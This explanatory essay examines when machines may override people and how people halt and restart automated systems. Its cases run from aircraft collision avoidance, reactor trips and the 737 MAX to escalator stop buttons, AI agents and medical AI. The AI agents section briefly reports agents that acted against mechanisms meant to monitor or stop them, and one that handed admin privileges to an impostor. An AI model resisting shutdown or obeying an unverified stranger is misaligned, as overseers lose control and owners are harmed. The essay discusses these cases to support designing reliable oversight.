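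TCAS overrules the controller, but the pilot still flies the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. ICAO's rules also preserve the pilot in command's "full authority" to choose the best way to avoid a collision, which is hard to reconcile with an order never to manoeuvre against TCAS. A crew can still disobey TCAS, and Learmount describes a Boeing 767 whose crew climbed on a controller's instruction while an Airbus A319 was climbing on instructions from TCAS. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

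### Fighter aircraft and cars

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness because the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the system saved an unconscious student pilot over Arizona, and by 2021 the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

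The system's designers put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of avoiding collisions. The system therefore waits to act until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can override it or switch it off. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

Automatic emergency braking in cars uses sensors to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and shrinks by 10 metres a second, a collision is two seconds away. The car usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not respond.

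In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police crash reports for cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the back of other vehicles 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that could also brake by themselves did so 50% less often. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference could come from the car models or their drivers. Even so, it suggests that many drivers fail to act on a warning in time.

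The main drawback of automatic emergency braking is that a car may brake needlessly, and the car behind may not stop in time. In 2022 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 1.7 million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked for no apparent reason. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had limited its test cars' braking to avoid the same problem. United Nations rules on emergency braking in cars require that the driver be able to interrupt it.

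Drivers seem to resent some interventions more than others. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that brakes for an inattentive driver with one that stops a driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. The second car could use "hard protection", which briefly ignores the driver's steering, or "soft protection", which stiffens the wheel but still lets the driver turn it. In simulator experiments, drivers accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people mind more when a machine blocks something they want to do than when it does something they failed to do.

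### Reactor trips

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without an operator's approval. If a measurement such as pressure or power passes a set limit, the system triggers a shutdown, called a trip, by releasing control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. An engineering standard quoted in NRC (1999) defines the protective function to cover the whole sequence, from sensing the danger to completing the response.

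Once a reactor trip begins, it has to finish. Review guidance from the NRC (2007) instructs inspectors to look for "seal-in" features, which keep the shutdown signal on even if the measurement that caused it returns to normal. The same rule applies when operators start a trip themselves. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* required manually started actions to go to completion too. Either the operators or the machine can trip the reactor, and neither can cancel the other's trip. This resembles the version of equal partnership in which either side may stop, although operators control what happens next, including the restart.

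A trip that nobody can cancel needs a reliable trigger. Many reactors measure each important quantity through four separate channels and trip if any two of them detect a danger. As an invented example, suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and the channels fail independently. With four channels, the chance of a false trip falls to about 0.06%, because it takes two false alarms at once, and the chance of missing a danger falls to about 4 in a million, because it takes three failures at once.

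This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but if all four run the same faulty software, they may fail together. NRC staff therefore look for different kinds of backup as well as extra copies. Under their guidance, a trip system that loses power should normally shut the reactor down, and a computer failure should not prevent operators from starting protective actions by hand.

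Emergency cooling is harder to design this way, because a safe state is less obvious for a pump or a valve than for a reactor's control rods. Many of these pumps and valves stay as they are if the control system fails.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure but failed to close, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel made the valve appear shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

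A reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay and needs cooling. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators reduced the flow a few minutes later because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained not to let it fill completely. But the reactor was losing water. Part of the core later lay exposed for hours, and about half of it melted, although little radioactive material escaped from the plant.

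At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling correctly came on automatically, but the operators had the authority to override it and did so. Other investigators had therefore blamed operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but did not think this explained its fundamental causes. The Commission looked at what had confused the operators, because turning the water down is sensible for someone who believes the reactor has too much.

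Afterwards the regulator told operators of similar reactors to leave the emergency pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point or other cooling was working. Operators kept the authority to cut back the flow, since the pumps cannot run at full power forever, but they needed different evidence before using it. Changing the required evidence is perhaps a better response to bad overrides than banning overrides, provided that operators have time to check.

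### Comparing expected losses

Engineers can use decision theory to work out whether a machine should act without permission. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing the expected value of having a person respond to a failure with that of having a machine respond. Their method needs the probability that each will miss a real failure or respond to a false alarm, how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be, and how common failures are.

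In a simplified form, suppose a sensor has detected a possible hazard. The machine can act at once, or leave the decision to a person. Let

- *p* be the chance that the hazard is real;
- *h* be the chance that the person acts in time if it is real;
- *g* be the chance that the person acts if it is a false alarm;
- *L* be the loss if nobody acts against a real hazard;
- *F* be the cost of acting needlessly.

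Assume that acting in time always prevents the loss. If the machine acts, the only expected cost is that of a needless action, (1 − *p*)*F*. If the person decides, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *h*)*L* for hazards the person misses, plus (1 − *p*)*gF* for false alarms the person acts on. Subtracting this last term from both sides shows that the machine should act if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)*F* < *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

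Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hazard is real, and that the person would act in time in 60% of real emergencies and would also act in 20% of false alarms. Failing to act in a real emergency causes a loss of 100, and a needless action causes a loss of 5. If the machine acts whenever the person would not, the expected loss from its needless actions is 0.7 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.8, and the expected loss it prevents is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. The machine should therefore act, even though there is a 70% chance that the alarm is false.

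If a needless action does 100 units of harm, the left side rises to 56 and the person should decide. The machine should not act even if the person would never act in time, because the right side would then be only 30. A supervisor's slowness therefore does not by itself justify automating an action that could do as much harm as the hazard. With the original figures for the person, the machine would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the hazard was real before acting.

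Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to warnings. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver is not responding, and then gets the driver to respond. Automatic braking does not need the last step. If the computer succeeds at the first step 95% of the time and at the second 98% of the time, braking prevents 93% of the accidents. If only 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time, warnings prevent 65%. (These percentages are also invented.)

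Automatic action also gives a machine more time to gather evidence, which can reduce false alarms. A late warning leaves the driver less time to respond, but an automatic brake can wait longer because it reacts almost immediately. The fighter aircraft's system uses this advantage by delaying its recovery until the last moment.

Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation compares how often each system works but does not account for how much harm its mistakes do. They acknowledge that false braking does more harm than a false warning. The full comparison depends heavily on *F*, which designers can get badly wrong.

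### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

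On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings that were far too high, which set off MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it again more than 20 times before they lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

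Pilots could stop MCAS with switches that cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when another crew used the switches and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and no cockpit message showed when it was acting. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

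In 2024, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, used these two accidents to describe automation that is "wrong, strong, and silent". It is wrong when its internal model does not match the real situation, so an action that would be right if the model were accurate does harm. It is strong when it has enough authority to do serious damage, and silent when people cannot easily see what it is doing or why. They regard this as an old danger that grows as organisations give more authority to more autonomous systems.

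Silence is particularly harmful because conflict with a machine can impair a person's judgement. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment in which a conflict with automation led operators to persist with what they were doing and focus too narrowly. People in that state would find it hard to identify which of an aircraft's systems is counteracting their inputs.

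MCAS would have looked acceptable in the expected-loss comparison because Boeing assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation within seconds, which made *F* small. In practice the pilots faced several alarms at once while MCAS kept activating, so *F* could be as large as the loss of the aircraft. The harm from a machine's mistake depends partly on whether people can recognise and undo it, and engineers have to test that with ordinary crews.

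### Conditions for machine authority

The cases differ mainly in what sets the machine off, what it then does, and whether people can stop it:

| System | Trigger | Action | How people can stop or refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Signals exchanged between aircraft | Tells the crew to climb or descend | The pilot can decline to follow it |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Predicted path and terrain map | Rolls upright and pulls up | The pilot can override it |
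| Emergency braking | Distance and closing speed | Brakes | The driver can interrupt it |
| Reactor trip | Several separate channels | Shuts down the reactor | Nobody can, once it starts |
| Original MCAS | One sensor | Pushes the nose down repeatedly | The crew can cut the motor's power |

All five have a narrow function, which makes them easier to test but does not make them safe. MCAS had only one function, but during development Boeing extended it from unusual high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight as well, and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far at each activation. A narrow function is good protection only if engineers repeat their safety analysis whenever they extend it.

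The more dangerous an automatic action is, the more important it is to test what triggers it. The tests have to include failed sensors, because a program that responds correctly to accurate readings may still cause a crash when a reading is false. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It also acts only once for each apparent emergency, and its action is limited so that pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the controls.

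An action is safe if it does little harm when the alarm is false. A needless emergency shutdown of a reactor loses the owner some electricity and puts some strain on the plant, but needlessly pushing an aircraft towards the ground can kill everyone on board. Timing also matters, because braking that is harmless on an empty road can cause a collision when a lorry is close behind.

When a machine wrongly overrules a person, a way to disengage it helps only if the person knows about it and can use it in time. In 1994 the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 accidentally set their Airbus to abandon its landing at Nagoya, Japan. They pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot adjusted the tail to push the nose up. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard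 enough on the controls, but the airline had not yet installed it. The pilots could also have switched the autopilot off if they had understood what it was doing.

Operators cannot cancel a reactor trip halfway. This exception to the right to disengage is reasonable because the triggers are reliable and a false trip does relatively little harm, whereas cancelling a necessary trip could cause a disaster. The right to disengage is therefore most important where the trigger is doubtful or the action is dangerous.

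These conditions will be harder to meet with AI that learns from examples. A reactor shuts down automatically at pressures engineers can specify, but they cannot list every image that a trained camera system will mistake for a pedestrian. They can still test how often the system makes such mistakes and combine it with a simpler sensor, such as radar, before allowing it to brake hard.

### Authority that people grant and withdraw

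The person on the spot should not always have final authority over an automatic safety system, because that person may be unable to use it. A driver may have only two seconds to brake, and a pilot may be unconscious. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that machines must sometimes take authority without permission, and point out that a strict rule of constant human control would forbid automatic braking. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic seemed to contain such a rule, because it required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Countries later amended it to accept systems that meet international technical rules, or that a driver can override or switch off.

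The amendment is an example of people granting a machine authority in advance. Regulators and engineers choose the function and the trigger, and they can change either. They did so with TCAS, whose later version corrected problems in how it reversed climb and descend instructions, according to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Inagaki and Sheridan mention a movement towards people and machines as "equal" partners, but the machines in their examples control a single manoeuvre for a few seconds, not who may drive or whether the system stays in the car.

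However, people build all machines, so if we say that every machine's power is granted by people, the claim that humans have authority over machines becomes impossible to refute. The claim means something only if particular people can take the power back, know when they should, and can act before much harm occurs. Perez (2026) similarly argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a system requires institutions as well as a button, including rules on who may stop what and what evidence justifies it.

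The 737 MAX met the first of these conditions but not the others. Regulators always had the legal power to ground it. In an internal analysis after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and more than four months after the first.

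## Halting a running system and allowing it to restart

The right to halt a system involves deciding how to stop it and what must happen before it runs again. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing. It set no date for the fleet's return. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed a specified set of corrections before it could fly.

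Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, lists four questions that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system has to answer:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what risk of causing other harm?
- Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute one?

The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI had a good answer only to the first question.

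### Escalators, process plants and railways

An escalator is the simplest case. Anyone can see that a rider is caught and may press the stop button, and stopping usually makes people safer. Even so, people may not press it. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

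Making a stop button easy to find also makes it easy to misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

In a process plant, such as a refinery, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The equipment may hold material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If someone cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control or toxic gas may escape. Engineers therefore work out a shutdown sequence in advance, which trained operators or automatic equipment carry out.

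The person who first notices a danger in a plant may not be qualified to shut the plant down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

Qualified staff can still misread the evidence. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

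On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway therefore required the guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing one go off, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal too.

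Passengers on a modern British train can raise an alarm, but they cannot always stop the train. The alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers have to know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as its designers intended, but the passengers saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

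### AI agents

An AI agent is harder to stop because it usually runs on several companies' equipment. One company may operate the model, while another runs the program that turns the model's output into actions. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to other services, the servers running the program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Work may continue at one place after a halt at another. If the model stops producing output, for example, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Halting the agent at any of these places also won't recall messages it has sent or reverse payments it has made.

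The organisation that notices an AI system causing harm may not be the one that controls it. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and stopped it with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which controlled the AI agents responsible, took another four days to trace the attack to them.

Some AI agents have acted against mechanisms meant to monitor or stop them. Training or instructing an agent to accept a stop is therefore not enough, and the means of stopping it must be outside its reach. This is possible because a model can send an email or open a valve only through ordinary software, which uses passwords and permissions. People can revoke these from a separate system that the agent cannot access. The records needed to judge the agent's behaviour should also be outside its reach.

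An agent can also obey the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. Anyone can be allowed to press an escalator's stop button because only people nearby can reach it, but a stop command sent over the internet could come from anywhere. A system independent of the agent therefore has to check who sent the command and whether they have the authority to give it.

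Perez imagines an agent that lets a kitchen oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. He would require makers of equipment that agents control to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

### Stop categories and emergency stops

Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 numbers from 0 to 2. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for industrial robots:

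- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

On a circular saw, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motor, and the blade may keep spinning for a while. In a category 1 stop, the motor can slow the blade before losing power. A category 2 stop halts the blade but leaves the motor ready to turn it again, which is convenient for a short pause but dangerous for someone reaching in to free a trapped hand.

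An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, according to a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL. The detailed rules are in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must override the machine's other operations without interfering with protective functions such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire.

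Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button because a colleague's arm is caught in a conveyor belt. If a third worker sees only that the belt has stopped and releases the button, the belt stays still because starting it requires a separate command. ISO also requires the machine's instructions to tell people to inspect the machine before they reset the stop.

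The standard also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that someone in an emergency can press the button without first considering the consequences. Designers therefore have to work out beforehand what a stop will do in every state the machine can be in. One button normally stops the whole machine, but designers may limit it to one section if stopping all the linked machinery would create further hazards.

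### Who may stop and who may restart

Safety rules often make it easier to stop work than to resume it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires crane operators on American building sites to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". Normally only one person at a time may direct the crane, but *Signals general requirements*, from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires anyone who notices a safety problem to give the stop signal. If the operator stops because of a safety problem and needs to discuss it with the person giving signals, work cannot resume until both agree that it is solved. If an operator refuses to handle a load, a qualified person must establish that there is no hazard, or no longer one, before work resumes, as OSHA (2010) explained when it introduced the rule.

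The principle that anyone may stop but only authorised people may restart makes sense when a needless stop costs little and a premature restart can kill. It is less convincing when the stop itself does harm. Let *q* be the share of stops that are justified, *H* the harm that a justified stop prevents, and *S* the harm that every stop causes. Compared with a machine that nobody can stop, letting everyone stop it reduces harm if

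*q* × *H* > *S*

Suppose one stop in ten is justified, and a justified stop prevents 100 units of harm. An open right to stop is then worthwhile as long as each stop causes less than 10 units. That is plausible for an escalator. If each stop causes 60 units, more than 60% of stops would have to be justified, which is a lot to expect from passers-by. (These figures are invented, but misuse is a real problem. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018.)

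Allowing only trained staff to stop the system should raise *q*, but some necessary stops will then come late or not at all. A compromise is to let anyone request a stop and have a trained person or a tested automatic procedure determine how it happens, as on a train between stations.

### When stopping is dangerous

ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A ventilator that breathes for an unconscious patient is one such machine. If AI adjusts the pressure and timing of the breaths and a visitor sees the patient struggling, the visitor should be able to call for help immediately but not to cut off the air.

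The staff need a control that halts the AI while the ventilator keeps running. The ventilator should then switch to fallback settings that a clinician has approved for that patient, because the AI's latest settings may be what is harming the patient. Someone has to keep the fallback settings up to date.

The rule on restarting also has to distinguish between the AI and the ventilator. If the ventilator stops by accident, anyone competent should restart it immediately, without waiting for permission. But if someone has halted the AI, it should not regain control of the patient's breathing until a clinician has found out why.

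Stopping a driverless car on a motorway raises a similar problem. If a passenger presses a stop button, the car should normally leave the traffic and park, which can take a minute or more. But the passenger may have pressed the button because the car is steering badly, in which case the same software cannot be trusted to steer it to the hard shoulder. A separate, simpler system could stop the car gradually in its lane with its hazard lights on. That is also dangerous, though possibly less so than continuing. The car's designers have to compare these dangers in advance because the passenger cannot be expected to.

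If a car has stopped in a traffic lane, a strict restart rule could make matters worse by keeping it there until an engineer has inspected it. The rule should therefore restrict the car's return to normal service but allow someone to move it a short distance to safety before the inspection. Waymo already gives some of its remote staff a limited power to do this.

A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil stood parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Both hand brakes and air brakes were holding it, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure stopped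 trains. The EU's AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which a high-risk system must come to a halt.

### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez studied what stopped AI systems in real cases of harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers, recording what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had mostly fixed in advance, and decided some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

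In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, regulators and courts did most of the stopping, and a technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32. Perez classified none of the incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible but something necessary was missing. That was either the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping, or the technology itself:

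| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For most physical harms, a law giving someone the right to stop the system would not have been enough. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. A right to halt the car could not have saved the driver without technology that recognised the danger in time. However, the physical cases are few and varied. Of the 51 in which the necessary technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and only 24 involved vehicles or robots.

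The database contains reported harms, so it probably leaves out many systems that someone stopped before anything bad happened. The 80% figure therefore does not show that attempts to stop AI usually fail. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. He counted many doubtful cases as stops, and estimates that deciding them the other way would raise the figure to about 86%.

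The finding that authority was usually missing is less secure. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez also had them classify harms from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, although he accepts that reliable screening for such content is not technically feasible. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority, so much of the result for informational harms follows from how he defined the categories. The rule has little bearing on vehicles and robots.

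Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler tools. The study cannot show whether this was because people were warier of these systems or because the systems were more dangerous. Perez classified systems as resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 reported incidents of harm, but many of the incidents predate today's agents.

### Forty sets of rules, seven binding

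Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Four of the seven apply to a service or its use, not to the running system. California's act, for instance, can end a company's licence to use an AI system if the company alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

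The EU, Korea and Vietnam have rules that do apply to a system in operation, but they give the power to different people:

- In the EU, the stop button is for the overseer, and an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous. No public authority may press the button.
- In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
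- In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the responsible authorities can require them to suspend or recall it.

Korea's rule has the clearest evidence requirement, but so many agencies can use it that each may assume another will act. The EU's rule leaves the decision to the organisation using the AI system, which is close to the danger but may know too little about the system to recognise a fault, and may not control all the equipment it runs on.

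The survey understates the powers available over physical systems, because Perez left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, requires officials to suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not safe to operate. An aviation regulator can likewise ground an aircraft without a law on AI.

None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Similarly, no law set conditions for lifting the export-control order that the US government issued to Anthropic in June 2026. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the government cited a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked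 the method.

Perez proposes letting governments order companies that run AI infrastructure to interrupt particular activities when serious harm is imminent. In each order, the government would give its reasons, set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Automatic expiry protects companies and their users from a stop that continues only because no official wants to take responsibility for ending it. For a system that can kill, however, the expiry of an order should not by itself allow a restart, just as releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine.

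## How authority is arranged in medicine

Medical law gives licensed people the power to approve treatment. A nurse may see that a patient needs a drug and a pharmacist may have it on the shelf, but a licensed prescriber normally has to authorise it. The Utah Department of Commerce points out in *Policy Work* that these rules were written on the assumption that a licensed person would do the work. They do not always fit software that prepares an order or issues one itself.

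American states disagree about how to regulate AI in medicine. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale made for medicine:

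- **A0, informational support:** the software supplies information.
- **A1, advisory support:** it recommends something.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it prepares an action and waits for a person to authorise it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it acts by itself within set limits.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it manages care and adapts what it does.

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most for authority. At A1, software might suggest an antibiotic, but a doctor who agrees still has to choose the dose and enter the order. At A2, the software has already filled in the order and the doctor only has to sign it. This saves time but makes it easy to approve an order without thinking, so Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the order goes to the pharmacy within limits that people have approved,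 but nobody approves it for that patient at that time. The boundary between A2 and A3 matches the one between levels 5 and 6 of the older ten-level scale.

A level belongs to one task in one workflow, so a single product can have several. In the Swedish screening trial, the software determined by itself how many radiologists would read a scan, which is probably A3, but it only advised them on whether the woman might have cancer, which is A1. Other systems fit roughly as follows:

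| Level | Example | Who approves the individual case |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Software that looks up medical evidence for a doctor | There is no action to approve |
| A1 | Epic's sepsis warnings | A clinician decides what to do |
| A2 | Utah's prescription pilot, first phase | A doctor, before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| A3 | Eye screening for people with diabetes | Nobody |
| A4 | Software that manages a heart patient's treatment for months | Nobody |

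The A4 example is still a goal. A US government research agency has started a programme to build AI agents that manage heart disease.

Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and do not treat a higher level as an improvement. They propose that hospitals record what each system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse has a defined scope of practice. If those conditions are not met, the hospital should be able to withhold an action, move the system down a level or suspend it. The scale is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different people would assign the same system the same level.

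### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, and many do not get them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's surgery photographs both eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

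The FDA wanted evidence from the kind of clinic that would use the device. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. They had set the pass marks beforehand at 85% for detecting disease and 82.5% for correctly identifying healthy eyes. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%.

The FDA also limited the test to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Pregnant women should not have it because their eye disease can progress quickly. The maker must train the staff who take the photographs and specify which changes to the software could affect its safety.

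People therefore exercise validation authority over the system but not over each result. A specialist will examine the patients whom the software refers, which catches its false alarms. Nobody rechecks the patients it clears, and at 87.2% sensitivity they will include about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. These missed cases are easier to accept when the disease usually progresses over years, unlike sepsis, and when the patients would otherwise not have been examined. The company has said that it accepts malpractice liability for the software's errors, so patients can sue it.

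### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has taken a different route to A3, reducing human review in stages while patients use the system. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules for a company. In October 2025 the office signed a contract with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

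A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. But the list of about 190 permitted drugs includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners for which a wrong decision can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding.

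The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

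Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The state can end the contract at any time and for any reason. It agreed not to discipline doctors whose names appear on renewals the software authorised, if they had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

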